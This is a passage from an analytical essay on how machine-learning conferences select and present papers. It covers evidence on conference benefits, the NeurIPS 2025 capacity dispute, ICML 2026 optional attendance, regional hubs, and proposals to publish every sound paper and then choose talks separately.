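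The relative increases are large (63% and 125%), but the absolute ones are small. An attendee would have to be free to see talks on about 67 marked papers to cite one more of them. Across all users in the data, the talks led to about 1,345 extra cases of a user citing a paper, or roughly one for every two users. But people also learn a great deal from talks on papers they never cite.

The effect also depended on how similar the paper was to the attendee's earlier work, which Teplitskiy and colleagues measured by comparing titles and abstracts. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the probability of a citation within two years.

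| Distance from the attendee's own work | Marked papers | Other papers in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Second quarter | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Most distant quarter | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Only the increases of 2.7, 1.8 and 1.9 points are statistically significant at the 5% level. So the talks mainly made people aware of work close to their own that they had missed. This gives little support to the hope that a very large conference spreads ideas between distant specialities.

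People may arrange their timetables to avoid clashes with the papers they care about most, which would inflate the estimates. When Teplitskiy and colleagues left out all the papers that had no clash, about half the data, the effect on marked papers rose from 1.5 points to 4.3. They take this as support for their method, and suggest the effect may have risen because younger researchers mark more papers, have more clashes and learn more from talks. But the estimate is still a rough guide to the size of the effect, because it changed so much when those papers were removed. More than half the data also came from two conferences, one on human-computer interaction and one on computer-supported cooperative work.

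The study's larger limitation for machine learning is that it covered talks, while nearly all machine-learning authors present posters. People at a talk usually stay in their seats for the next one, but visitors to a poster hall can walk past anything that doesn't interest them. Accidental discoveries may therefore be rarer at posters, though a reader with a question may learn more there. None of these studies separates the two.

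### Putting possible collaborators in a room

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School for *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned scientists who were interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions in which the scientists told each other about their work. Two people in the same session had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16% for two people in different sessions.

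That is a 75% increase, produced by a single conversation between people who already worked for the same institution and could have met at any time. Because of the random assignment, like-minded people seeking each other out cannot explain it. But the scientists had come because of a grant, so they had an immediate reason to find a partner, and a joint application is a smaller commitment than a finished paper. People at a machine-learning conference have far more possible partners but usually no such reason to approach one.

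*Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) studied four conferences where organisers assigned participants to discussion groups. Pairs who later collaborated had spent 63% more time together than pairs who did not, after adjusting for group size. The difference was equivalent to 15 extra minutes in a group of four, or 45 in a group of twelve. Organisers may have put people with shared interests together, so some of these pairs might have collaborated anyway.

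In three of these studies, the effects were strongest among people who already worked on similar things. The political scientists found partners in their own subject at other universities, the computer scientists cited papers close to theirs, and Boudreau and colleagues found a larger effect among scientists with the same specialisation. This suggests that organisers could make meetings much more useful by grouping people by topic, as workshops do, which they can do without ranking the papers.

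### Meetings that accept nearly everyone

Large meetings in physics and neuroscience accept nearly every abstract submitted. Organisers can sort thousands of these paragraph-long summaries by subject without judging whether the results are right. Journals make that judgment, so readers and hiring committees can learn little about a study's quality from its inclusion in the programme.

The American Political Science Association divides the work in a similar way, although it does select papers for its annual meeting. It chooses papers separately for a leading journal it publishes, the *American Political Science Review*. Nearly half the papers at its meetings came from authors with no recent publications. De Leon and McQuillin's results suggest that such people gain the most from attending.

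A physicist can still present work at a conference after a journal rejects the paper, and hear objections to it while revising. But if NeurIPS rejects a paper, a machine-learning researcher has to find a workshop or wait for the next deadline.

### Which gains depend on selecting papers?

Most of the social benefits of a conference don't depend directly on how selective it is. A tutorial or a chance meeting in a corridor is as valuable at a conference that accepts every paper as at one that accepts a quarter. But acceptance affects who comes, because an author with nothing to present may get no travel money. A conference could remove that obstacle by offering more people a poster, provided that their employers agreed to pay for them to present a less prestigious one.

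Meetings with little selection can draw large crowds. The neuroscience meeting that Grudin described was larger than ICML in Seoul. But neuroscientists have had decades to get used to the arrangement, and their universities already accept an abstract as a reason to travel. A less selective NeurIPS might not draw as many people in its first year.

Selection matters more for posters, because visitors have limited time. Someone who spends five minutes at each poster for four hours a day over three days will see 144 posters, about 2% of the papers that ICML accepted in 2026. If ICML had given every submission a poster, the share would have been 0.6%. Visitors need a second filter in either case, and ICML already pointed them to Scholar Inbox, which recommends papers and builds a personal agenda. Unlike a committee's decision, this kind of filter can reflect what each visitor works on.

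The committee's filter is more useful to people who are browsing. Someone who stops at an unfamiliar poster at ICML knows that a few reviewers found the work acceptable. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured unplanned discoveries at conferences that had reviewed their papers, and there might be fewer such discoveries if the neighbouring talks were unreviewed. A check for soundness might be enough to prevent that decline. Committees can hardly tell papers apart near the cut-off, so a visitor would lose almost nothing by meeting rejected authors as well as accepted ones.

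Talks need the strictest selection, because a bad one wastes a whole audience's time. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue for keeping formal presentations central to conferences, partly because informal networking is likely to be less inclusive. A newcomer can walk into any talk but may not know anyone at the coffee break. This is a good reason to choose talks carefully, but organisers can choose them from papers that are already published.

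In the 2012 survey of ICML attendees, a respondent with an accepted paper proposed that the conference accept papers throughout the year, with no fixed limit on their number, and list them all equally in the proceedings. Any author could present a poster or a short talk, with no extra credit for doing so, and the organisers would choose a much smaller set of papers for the main sessions.

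## Should the size of the venue affect which papers are published?

If authors must present every accepted paper, a conference can accept only as many papers as fit on its programme. For posters, the limit is the number of boards multiplied by the number of sessions. ICML 2026 held eight poster sessions in three days. David Bellamy's dataset *icml 2026* (2026), which he compiled from the conference website and OpenReview, lists 5,872 scheduled main-conference papers, about 730 per session. Organisers can add boards or sessions, but they choose the building before authors submit, so they can't know how many good papers it will need to hold.

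The proceedings are a website, so the size of the venue doesn't limit how many papers they can include. They also don't have to be ready for the meeting. PMLR published *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), the volume of papers from ICML 2026, on 29 September, eleven weeks after the conference in Seoul ended.

The chairs of ICLR recently explained why they review papers instead of letting anyone set up a poster. Reviewing helps researchers find work that deserves attention, gives authors a reason to improve their papers, shows non-experts which results are credible, and helps institutions decide who gets jobs and grants. None of these reasons depends on the size of the venue. If a conference rejects a good paper because the hall is full, an employer will take the rejection as a judgment on the work.

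### The dispute over NeurIPS 2025

In 2025 some researchers came to believe that NeurIPS had rejected papers for lack of space. *When Acceptance Isn't Enough*, a post by Sylvia on a forum about peer review, repeated an allegation by an anonymous Reddit user, apparently a senior area chair, that NeurIPS had rejected about 400 papers for this reason after their reviewers and area chairs had approved them. The post also quotes a named senior area chair who estimated the number at 300–400, and another researcher who had heard that area chairs were rejecting papers with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 to control the acceptance rate.

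These are all allegations. The main source is anonymous, the other quotations are second-hand, and the post reproduces no document to support the figure. The post also says there were more than 30,000 submissions, although NeurIPS counted 21,575 valid ones, and it ends with an advertisement for the forum's own paper-reviewing service.

The post's headline overstates even the allegation by calling the 400 papers "accepted". According to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, senior area chairs were to discuss all proposed decisions with the program chairs between 28 August and 10 September, and authors would hear on 18 September. Until then, an area chair's approval was only a recommendation. Senior area chairs were to look hardest at borderline papers, and the guidelines do not mention space. A paper with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 would have been borderline.

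In their account of the 2025 review process, the NeurIPS program chairs acknowledged that some people thought papers of the usual standard had been rejected for lack of space. They wrote that they had to keep space in mind, had been open about this with the senior area chairs, and had monitored it closely. But after they had settled the borderline papers and outliers, the number of acceptances was "comfortably lower" than the venue could hold. They concluded that space had played a negligible role compared with scientific merit. They did not give the venue's capacity or respond to the figure of 400.

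Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose that in late August the area chairs had recommended more papers than the venue could hold, and the program chairs told the senior area chairs so. The senior area chairs might then have become stricter with borderline papers, bringing the final total below capacity. Limited space would have changed some decisions even though the venue was never full. The program chairs may also have reversed some recommendations in their usual calibration, and disappointed people may have blamed the lack of space.

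The public evidence favours the program chairs on the final count, and nothing reliable supports the figure of 400. NeurIPS could settle most of the dispute by publishing how many posters the venue could hold and how many positive recommendations it reversed in 2024 and 2025.

If the allegation were correct, NeurIPS would have accepted about 5,690 papers without the cuts, or 26.4% of submissions instead of 24.5%. Committees can hardly tell papers near the cut-off apart, so cutting 400 of them would barely have changed the average quality of the programme. But their authors would have lost a publication and had to resubmit elsewhere, where other reviewers would have had to read the same papers.

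### Publishing a paper without a poster

ICML's optional attendance, which lets authors publish a paper without presenting it, removes most of the reason for rejecting papers to fit the venue. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues listed the option among several measures to support authors and reviewers, and did not mention space. ICML did not support virtual or hybrid presentations, so authors who stayed away could not present.

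Many people still wanted to attend. On 24 May, six weeks before the meeting, ICML (2026) announced that it had capped in-person registration slightly below the venue's legal limit. General registration then sold out for the first time in the conference's history. ICML counted 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online on the opening day. The in-person count was about two and a half times the attendance in Vancouver a year earlier.

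The organisers reserved places for sponsors, workshop organisers and authors with accepted papers who had not yet registered. The general public competed for the few that were left. NeurIPS had done something similar in 2024, when it held a lottery for people who were not authors. An author whose paper was rejected therefore had less chance of attending a crowded conference, even with money for the trip. Under these rules the size of the venue no longer had to affect which papers were published, but acceptance still affected who could attend.

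ICML does not seem to have published the number of authors who used the option. Bellamy's dataset gives a rough idea, since 469 of the 6,341 accepted main-track papers it lists (7.4%) are not on the timetable. Some of these may be missing for other reasons, such as errors in collecting the data, and the dataset has 211 fewer papers than ICML's official count of 6,552. The number of virtual registrations doesn't help much, because one author may have registered for several papers and some people presumably registered just to watch.

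If 7% is about right, the option saves a modest amount of space. It would have covered the alleged cuts at NeurIPS, since 400 papers would also have been about 7% of the total. But the chairs have to decide how many papers to accept before they know how many authors will stay at home. To remove the limit, they would have to promise publication without promising a poster, and allocate the poster boards separately. ICML did not go that far, and its acceptance rate was close to ICLR's, so its chairs don't appear to have used the option to accept a larger share.

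Authors who stay at home still have their paper published but miss the meeting. This works well for a senior researcher who travels often anyway, and for anyone who cannot get a visa it is much better than losing the publication. But De Leon and McQuillin, who studied the cancelled political science meeting, found that presenting mainly benefited less established authors, who may also be the least able to travel.

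Other conferences still expect authors to attend. The AISTATS 2027 *Call for Papers* asks at least one author of each accepted paper to register and present, with possible exceptions for visa problems and travel emergencies. ICML's program chairs set the rules each year, so authors may not have the 2026 option at ICML 2027.

### More cities

Conferences can also find more floor space by meeting in several places at once. In 2025 NeurIPS had its main site in San Diego and a second in Mexico City. It also endorsed EurIPS, a meeting in Copenhagen organised by European researchers, where authors could present accepted NeurIPS papers. In 2026 the sites are Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

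The 2025 arrangement did not let authors choose freely between cities. *Towards decentralized ML conferences* (2025), an essay by organisers of a local meeting in Paris, welcomed EurIPS but objected that at least one author of every accepted paper still had to register for San Diego. Until 2024 a virtual registration had been enough. Authors who could not or would not enter the United States had somewhere else to present, but they still had to pay to register for San Diego. NeurIPS's 2026 rules partly meet this objection, because they require a presentation at an official site and there are now three.

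Adding sites raises the limit on acceptances but doesn't remove it. NeurIPS openly applies such a limit to workshops. It accepted 21.5% of the proposals for Sydney, 25.4% for Paris and 23.6% for Atlanta, and these rates depended partly on the rooms available. This is reasonable for workshops because a workshop is a meeting and needs a room, whereas people can read a paper without one.

ICML has kept to a single site, and in 2026 it warned that it had no official satellite meetings and had not endorsed any event that used its name. The conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which covers language technology, set a much lower limit than ICML's, capping attendance in San Diego at 3,500 people a day because of catering and the space for plenary sessions. ACL (2026) explained that a larger crowd would significantly raise the cost per person. So a venue's capacity depends partly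 on how much the organizers decide to spend.

### Proposals for regional hubs

*Towards decentralized ML conferences* proposes running hubs of at most 2,000 people alongside a central venue, each with posters, talks, keynotes and workshops. The main conference would officially endorse the hubs, pass on some registration fees to them, and let authors present at a hub instead of the central venue. The hubs might eventually replace the central venue.

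The essay's evidence comes from NeurIPS in Paris, a two-day meeting held the week before NeurIPS since 2021. The latest one had about 300 participants and 100 posters. Three or four researchers can organise it on top of their usual jobs, and participants praised the depth of the discussions. However, many people who sign up don't come, which the organisers attribute to free admission. The feedback comes from people who chose a small meeting, so it cannot show that most NeurIPS attendees would prefer one.

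*Position*, by Nuo Chen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, goes further. Their Community-Federated Conference would have three parts:

- A consortium of academic societies would review papers throughout the year on one platform and publish the accepted ones in global proceedings.
- Authors would then present at a regional hub of their choice, run by a university, laboratory or student group.
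- Online, the hubs would share live keynotes from a host hub that changes each time, permanent poster halls, and discussion channels for each subject.

Under this plan, the size of the venue could not limit publication, because papers would be accepted before anyone booked a poster. Chen and colleagues think adding sites to the present system is not enough, since all the reviewing still happens in the same annual rush and one site may come to seem more prestigious than the others.

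Hubs have 500 to 1,500 people in the description of the plan, but 50 to 200 in a summary table near the beginning. This difference greatly affects how many hubs it would take to replace NeurIPS 2025, which had about 26,000 registrants and 5,290 main-track papers. The table below shows the number needed if people and papers were spread evenly.

| People per hub | Hubs needed | Papers per hub |
|---|---|---|
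| 2,000 | 13 | 407 |
| 1,500 | 18 | 294 |
| 500 | 52 | 102 |
| 200 | 130 | 41 |
| 50 | 520 | 10 |

Thirteen or eighteen hubs seem feasible for a field with this many universities and companies, but five hundred would be more like a series of departmental seminars.

### How much travel would hubs save?

Chen and colleagues estimate that flights to NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver produced the equivalent of 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the city's residents produce in a day. They counted only the 3,836 people who were first authors of accepted papers, and assumed that each made a return trip from their institution. This comes to 2.15 tonnes per person. Their appendix gives the emission factor as 0.158 tonnes per passenger-kilometre, which must be a slip for kilograms. With kilograms, the average return trip would be about 13,600 km, which is plausible for Vancouver.

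The true total was probably much higher, since Chen and colleagues put attendance at 13,307. If the other attendees had flown equally far, the total would be about 28,600 tonnes, though many of them may have lived closer. *Towards decentralized ML conferences* puts the yearly target for one person's emissions under the Paris agreement at 2 tonnes, which one flight to an average NeurIPS would use up.

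Hubs would cut these emissions only if people went to them instead of the main conference. NeurIPS in Paris is in a different week, so researchers can attend both. New sites may also attract people who would otherwise stay at home, which is good for access but adds trips. Chen and colleagues expect more than 90% of a hub's participants to come from its own region, but they have not tested this. A rule like ICML's cuts travel more directly, because when authors must present, at least one person has to travel for almost every extra paper the conference accepts.

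### What a divided meeting would lose

A very large conference is less of a shared event than it sounds. In Seoul, ICML warned attendees about poor wifi in the plenary hall and streamed the keynotes into several rooms to spread out the crowd. People in the overflow rooms could have watched the keynotes from another city and missed little.

Time zones make this harder across three continents. When it is 9 a.m. in Atlanta in December, it is 3 p.m. in Paris and 1 a.m. the next day in Sydney. NeurIPS could show recordings, but no hour is convenient for a live discussion among all three sites.

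The more serious loss is that specialists would have fewer chance meetings if a conference were divided by region. A visitor has time for about 144 posters in three days whether the hall has 300 or 5,000, but in the larger hall they can choose the 144 closest to their own work. If a speciality's 50 NeurIPS papers were divided among 18 regional hubs, each hub would get about three. This matters because people who already work on similar subjects seem to gain most from meeting.

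Organisers could divide the conference by subject instead of by region, as some researchers suggested during the NeurIPS dispute. This would keep specialists together, but they would have to fly as far as they do now. Regional meetings would shorten journeys but separate some specialists. No study has compared the two arrangements for machine learning.

Small meetings have an advantage because people are more likely to run into each other twice, and the study of discussion groups found that time spent together was associated with later collaboration. Regional hubs would also help researchers who now attend no conferences because they lack money or a visa, or have children to look after.

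Chen and colleagues rely on the online part of their plan to reconnect specialists in different regions, but ICML's attendance figures are discouraging. The conference drew 10,806 people in 2020 and 8,863 in 2021, when it was online only. Once people could attend in person, the share attending online fell from 31% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. It was about 10% at the opening in 2026, when some authors had to register online just to have their papers published. Better software might make online meetings more attractive, but so far most people who can travel have preferred to attend in person.

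For now, small meetings mostly supplement the large ones. Pre-ICML@London, a one-day event at University College London on 2 July 2026, had a waiting list. Its organisers welcomed any poster on a subject that ICML covers, so a researcher whose paper ICML had rejected could present it there a few days before the conference opened in Seoul.

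## How would publishing all sound papers first and choosing talks afterwards work?

ICML lets authors publish a paper without presenting it, but its chairs still choose the papers in the usual way. Some researchers would go further and have reviewers check whether each paper is sound. A conference or journal would publish every paper that passed, and organisers would then choose some of the published papers for posters and talks. Computer scientists have proposed versions of this since 2009, and several journals and conferences already use parts of it.

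### Proposals before 2026

In 2009 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed that conferences meet less often, accept every reasonable paper for presentation and stop publishing proceedings. Journals would certify papers instead, as they do in other sciences. *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011) recounts two of his complaints: researchers were rushing to meet deadlines at the expense of quality and new ideas, and the field had split into so many conferences that none brought its community together.

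Halpern and Parkes also wanted journals to certify papers. Authors would post their papers on a public archive such as arXiv, and journals would review them without deadlines, leaving time for proper revision. Journals would have to become much faster, so they suggested page limits for papers that needed a quick decision, and more sharing of reviews. When Halpern edited the *Journal of the ACM*, authors could ask him to pass a rejected paper's reviews on to another journal. Halpern and Parkes also saw no reason to limit a paper to one certificate, since a paper that matters to two fields could get one from each.

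Machine-learning researchers took up the idea early. ECML PKDD (2012), a plan for the 2013 meeting of a European machine-learning conference, described a model that the organisers called very similar to Halpern and Parkes's. They hoped other conferences would also find it useful.

In *Publish Now, Judge Later*, Terry (2014), who worked at Microsoft Research, proposed that conferences keep reviewing papers but publish every "reasonable" submission. By this he meant a paper that contains something new, such as an idea, an experimental result, a check of earlier results or a better explanation. It must also use sound methods, explain the new part clearly enough for others to learn from it, and compare its results fairly with previous work. Reviewers would judge each paper against this definition and suggest improvements, but would no longer compare papers with each other.

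Terry wanted all accepted papers to have an equal place on the programme, ideally a talk of 10 to 15 minutes. This would be hard at the present scale, because ten thousand ten-minute talks would fill about 70 rooms for three eight-hour days.

People might not enjoy a meeting that accepts nearly everything. Talwar (2010), writing on a blog about the future of a theory conference, praised SODA, an algorithms conference that is fairly inclusive but rejects many reasonable papers. He found the mathematics and operations research meetings he attended that took nearly everything "the direct opposite of enjoyment", even when several sessions were in his own area. This is one person's experience, but it supports being selective about talks.

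Bengio proposed that a fast journal, perhaps the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), review all papers first. Each conference's committee would then pick its favourites from the accepted papers, with the reviews and scores already available, provided that the authors wanted to present. He hoped this would slow people down. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time. Authors who submit to a journal can't be sure which conference their paper will be ready for, so they have less reason to submit it half-finished. Bengio also wanted to stop authors from resubmitting the same paper to one conference after another until they drew favourable reviewers.

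### The ICML 2026 proposal

*Peer Review in ML/AI Conferences Should Separate Publication from Presentation*, a position paper at ICML 2026, proposes a process with four steps:

1. Reviewers evaluate whether a paper is correct.
2. The conference publishes every sound paper.
3. Members of the research community rate the published papers.
4. The organisers use these ratings to choose which papers to present.

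The conference would do both jobs without a journal, but it would make the decisions one after the other and on different grounds. A reviewer who found a paper correct but dull would have to accept it. Its dullness would count only in the third step, when many more people could give an opinion.

The third step depends on people being willing to rate papers. If a conference published about 10,000 papers and wanted ten ratings per paper, it would need 100,000 ratings, or about four from every person who registered for NeurIPS 2025. That is not much work if a rating takes a few minutes. But volunteers tend to choose what they read. Halpern and Parkes knew of no successful system in which people attached reviews to published papers. They pointed out that the people whose opinions we most want are busy, and that such a system would cover an odd assortment of papers. A conference could avoid this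 by assigning papers to raters, as it now assigns them to reviewers.

The ratings would not have to be very consistent to improve on the present method of choosing talks. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) point out in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees each chose between 25 and 29 of the papers they both reviewed for a spotlight or an oral, but agreed on only three. Ratings from a larger group might be more consistent, though they could also follow fashion.

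The position paper's other reform is a choice between two review tracks. One would stay anonymous, while the other would have signed reviews and the conference would release all its review data. The paper argues that the second track would make people more accountable for what they write and give researchers data for studying reviewing. Signed reviews could be more careful, because a careless report risks some embarrassment, but also more timid, because a junior reviewer who writes a harsh one may be criticising a future employer.

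If authors chose their own track, those who were well known or confident in their papers might prefer to be named, and that could explain any difference in scores between the tracks. A conference could avoid this problem by assigning willing authors to a track at random, as ICML did with its rules on language models.

### What would have happened to the NeurIPS 2025 submissions?

No one knows how many of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 were sound, so the table gives only a rough calculation. It assumes that reviewers judge soundness perfectly and that the conference keeps its 5,290 places for posters and talks.

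| Share of submissions that are sound | Papers published | Published papers per place | Papers without a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6,473 | 1.2 | 1,183 |
| 50% | 10,788 | 2.0 | 5,498 |
| 70% | 15,103 | 2.9 | 9,813 |

If half the submissions were sound, NeurIPS would have published about twice as many papers, and an author with a published paper would have had roughly an even chance of presenting it. The odds would be slightly better if some authors preferred to stay at home. The conference could also add poster sessions. At ICML's 2026 rate of 730 papers per session, 10,788 papers would need 15 sessions, while ICML held eight.

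The organisers would still have to refuse posters to half the published papers, probably with as many close calls as now, but the authors they turned away wouldn't need to resubmit.

Reviewers make mistakes about soundness too. Let *s* be the share of submissions that are sound and *e* the chance that the reviewers misjudge a paper, in either direction. The share of published papers that are unsound is then

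(1 − *s*)*e* / [*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*].

The next table uses *e* = 10%, which is a guess, and 1,000 submissions.

| Share sound | Sound papers published | Unsound papers published | Unsound share of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 25% | 225 | 75 | 25% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The value of a soundness certificate depends on what people submit as well as how carefully reviewers read. If AI tools made it easy to write plausible but unsound papers, the certificate would become less informative even if reviewers were as good as before. Selective conferences have the same problem, but their reviewers can also reject a dubious paper for being unimportant.

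### Journals and conferences that already separate the decisions

By 2011, Halpern and Parkes report, researchers could get a paper into VLDB, a leading database conference, only by submitting it to a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). They could submit at any time of year. The editors guaranteed reviews within two months and could ask for a revision before deciding. If the editors accepted a paper by a set date, its authors were offered a slot at the next conference.

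PVLDB freed reviewers from a single annual deadline, but every accepted paper still got a presentation slot, so it cannot show how a conference would choose among far more papers than it had room for. Neither can *ACM Transactions on Graphics*, which let authors present any of its papers at the graphics conference SIGGRAPH.

Researchers in language technology have gone further. Their journal, the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), publishes papers that authors can then present at conferences that sponsor it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also runs ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers in regular cycles. Authors take the finished reviews to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept the paper. The chairs can also place a solid paper that misses the main programme in *Findings*, a companion publication. This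 is a modest form of publishing first and selecting separately, though *Findings* carries less prestige.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that began in 2022. Its reviewers have mainly considered whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The paper does not have to be important. In August 2026 the editors announced on the journal's blog that they were also putting more emphasis on clear writing (TMLR, 2026).

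TMLR gives certifications to papers that deserve more attention, and decides on these separately from publication. For example, a paper on choosing which data to label has both an "Expert Certification" and a "J2C Certification" in TMLR's 24 May digest (TMLR, 2026). The J2C Certification makes a paper eligible for the Journal-to-Conference Track, which NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML run together.

The track is the clearest working example at the three conferences of separating acceptance from presentation. NeurIPS and its two partners modelled it on TACL. Any eligible JMLR paper can be put forward for presentation at one of the conferences, but a TMLR paper first needs one of three certifications. Papers from either journal must be recently published and cannot extend an earlier conference paper. The organisers check these conditions and do no further reviewing. They normally give each paper an ordinary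 poster and leave it out of the conference proceedings, because the journal has already published it.

ICLR and ICML each set a limit of 150 such papers for 2026 and promised to take every eligible request until the places ran out. That rule works when few people ask, but it would be a poor way to share 5,000 places among 10,000 papers because it would reward whoever filled in the form earliest. NeurIPS's 2026 journal track is small (88 papers), which suggests that the three conferences have not yet had to face this problem.

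Conferences have shown that they can trust a journal's review and give authors a poster without reviewing the paper again. At TMLR, editors can publish a paper and decide separately whether to recommend it with a certification.

### Would too many papers come in?

The most serious practical objection is that people would write more papers if every sound paper were accepted. Language models have already made papers quicker to produce. A journal or conference that promised to publish all sound work couldn't cap the number of papers it accepted, and could run out of reviewers.

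TMLR's experience in 2026 partly supports the objection. In June the editors announced a yearly quota of submissions for each author because submissions were growing rapidly. In September Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief, described inviting authors to discuss ten submissions they had written. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. He had picked papers that were already heading for rejection without review, so these authors were not typical. But a reviewer with only the PDF might not have noticed that its authors did not understand it.

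Selective conferences are overwhelmed too. Arbuzov and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than in 2025. A low acceptance rate evidently doesn't keep people away, so TMLR's criteria can't be the main cause of TMLR's growth. They may still add to it, because a dull but correct paper has a better chance at TMLR than at NeurIPS. That gives researchers more reason to write such papers, unless employers give the publication less credit.

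Authors might also split one study into several thin papers. Terry was not worried about this, because he thought short papers were a good way to share results quickly and that people who published many trivial ones would damage their reputations. ICML's chairs, Agarwal and colleagues, are more concerned, and announced a rule against "thinly sliced contributions" for 2026. Authors must treat their own simultaneous ICML submissions as prior work. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must give reviewers anonymous copies. A soundness-only conference could adopt the same rule to let reviewers see how little each paper adds.

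### Fewer resubmissions

Fewer resubmissions would offset some of the work created by the extra papers. Terry expected total submissions to fall because authors would no longer send good papers from one conference to the next.

Suppose authors submit a paper up to three times. If the chance of acceptance is 24.5% each time, reviewers assess each paper 2.3 times on average. Now suppose conferences accept all sound papers, half the papers are sound, and reviewers are right 90% of the time. A sound paper then needs 1.1 rounds of review on average and an unsound one 2.7, so the overall average is 1.9. Reviewers would save about 18% of their work. A 22% increase in the number of papers would cancel that saving, and NeurIPS grew by nearly twice that in 2026 alone.

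The calculation leaves out the repairs authors make between attempts, which are one of the main benefits of reviewing. By the same calculation, an unsound paper with a one-in-ten chance of getting past reviewers each time has a 27% chance of getting in somewhere within three attempts. Conferences could reduce this risk by passing a paper's reviews along with it to the next conference. Halpern did so only when the authors asked, and an author whose reviews described a fatal error would be unlikely to ask.

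The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Fortnow that if researchers write *X* papers a year and spend *Y* hours reviewing them, each paper gets *Y*/*X* hours on average, however they organise the process. Moving reviews from conferences to journals does not add reviewers. The average doesn't show how well the hours are used, and three committees that each read a paper from scratch may learn less than one that reads it properly. But Barak is right that the field can only handle a flood of papers with more reviewing time, less time per paper, or fewer papers.

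### Requiring authors to supply a reviewer

Conferences could get more reviewing time by requiring people who submit papers to review others. Halpern and Parkes liked the policy of an economics journal, the *B.E. Journal of Theoretical Economics*, which let authors either commit to reviewing two papers, each within 21 days, or pay $350 to submit. Anyone who chose reviewing and then finished late owed a $200 penalty.

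The ACL now has a stricter version, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October and limits papers under review to what the available reviewers can handle. Each submission should name a qualified person who will review or serve as a chair and who vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews for them. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any spare capacity, and the chairs reject the rest without review. Each author may submit at most 20 papers per cycle, including no more than five as first author.

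The ACL acted after receiving about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. By its count, 38% came from authors with no available publication record. People asked whether newcomers could each submit one paper without providing a reviewer. The organisers answered that most authors whose papers had come without a reviewer had submitted only one, so the exemption would have restored nearly all of that reviewing load. Instead, they are planning mentoring for newcomers, and they let authors name a qualified reviewer from outside the team.

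This rule would fit awkwardly with a promise to publish all sound work, because a sound paper that lost the lottery would go unpublished and unread. Reviewers' time would then limit publication, as floor space may now. That limit is easier to defend than one set by floor space, though, because a shortage of reviewers affects whether a conference can tell that a paper is sound.

### Limits on authors

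ICLR has also limited how many papers each author can submit. For 2027 the maximum is 20, and someone who has never published at a major conference or journal may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. By ICLR's count, fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers in the previous cycle, so the 20-paper cap can hardly have reduced the total number of submissions.

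In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule for new authors blocked 3.6% of submissions and saved about 4% of the reviewing hours. Authors who had entered the field in the latest cycle led 76% of the blocked papers, although they made up 29% of the authors in the model. The blocked papers were about as good as the rest, because past acceptances in the model came from the same unreliable process and were a weak sign of ability. A limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours, but it kept out about 6% of the best papers (the top 3%) because some prolific authors had more than two good ones.

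These results come from a model that assumes, among other things, that new authors write papers as good as everyone else's. If many newcomers submit work they cannot explain, as Shah's ten conversations might suggest, ICLR's rule would do more good than it does in the simulation. Strict quotas do at least make authors choose which of their papers deserve to be read. TMLR's yearly quota may work this way, and it is probably less harmful than a conference quota because an author who has used it up can submit elsewhere.

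### Ranking summaries before full review

Arbuzov and colleagues would prefer to keep all the papers and read most of them less closely. At two hours per review and three reviews per paper, they estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours of researchers' time, or 92 working years. Three-quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected.

Their alternative, the "staged funnel", would handle 1,000 submissions like this:

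| Stage | What happens | Papers left | Researchers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check | A language model turns back papers that are badly written or contain basic errors | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking summaries | Authors of other submissions sort short summaries, ten at a time | 300 | 1,600 |
| Full review | Three people read each remaining paper | 245 | 1,800 |

A language model drafts a summary of each paper, and the authors correct it. Twenty readers rank each summary against others by merit. Every submission must provide one reader, so the number of readers grows with the number of papers. Readers don't need to have published before.

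The total is 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 now. In the simulation, the funnel accepted 95.5% of the papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, while the present system accepted 74%. This again assumes that people judge a summary as well as they judge a whole paper. There is some support for this from ALMA, an observatory in Chile, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed much the same overall patterns as those of expert panels. But judging a proposal for future work differs from judging a paper, whose claims someone has to check.

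The funnel suits a conference that wants to find the best quarter of its submissions, but not one that wants to publish every sound paper. Only 300 papers get a full reading, so if 500 of the 1,000 were sound, at least 200 sound papers would get neither a full reading nor a written review.

*Let Papers Flow* (2026) accepts the growth in submissions and gives more of the work to machines. Automated systems would make the first pass, including assembling evidence about each paper, checking its integrity and sending it to suitable reviewers. People would govern the process. A conference could then look at every paper, provided the automated checks catch the errors that matter.

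### Is soundness easier to judge than significance?

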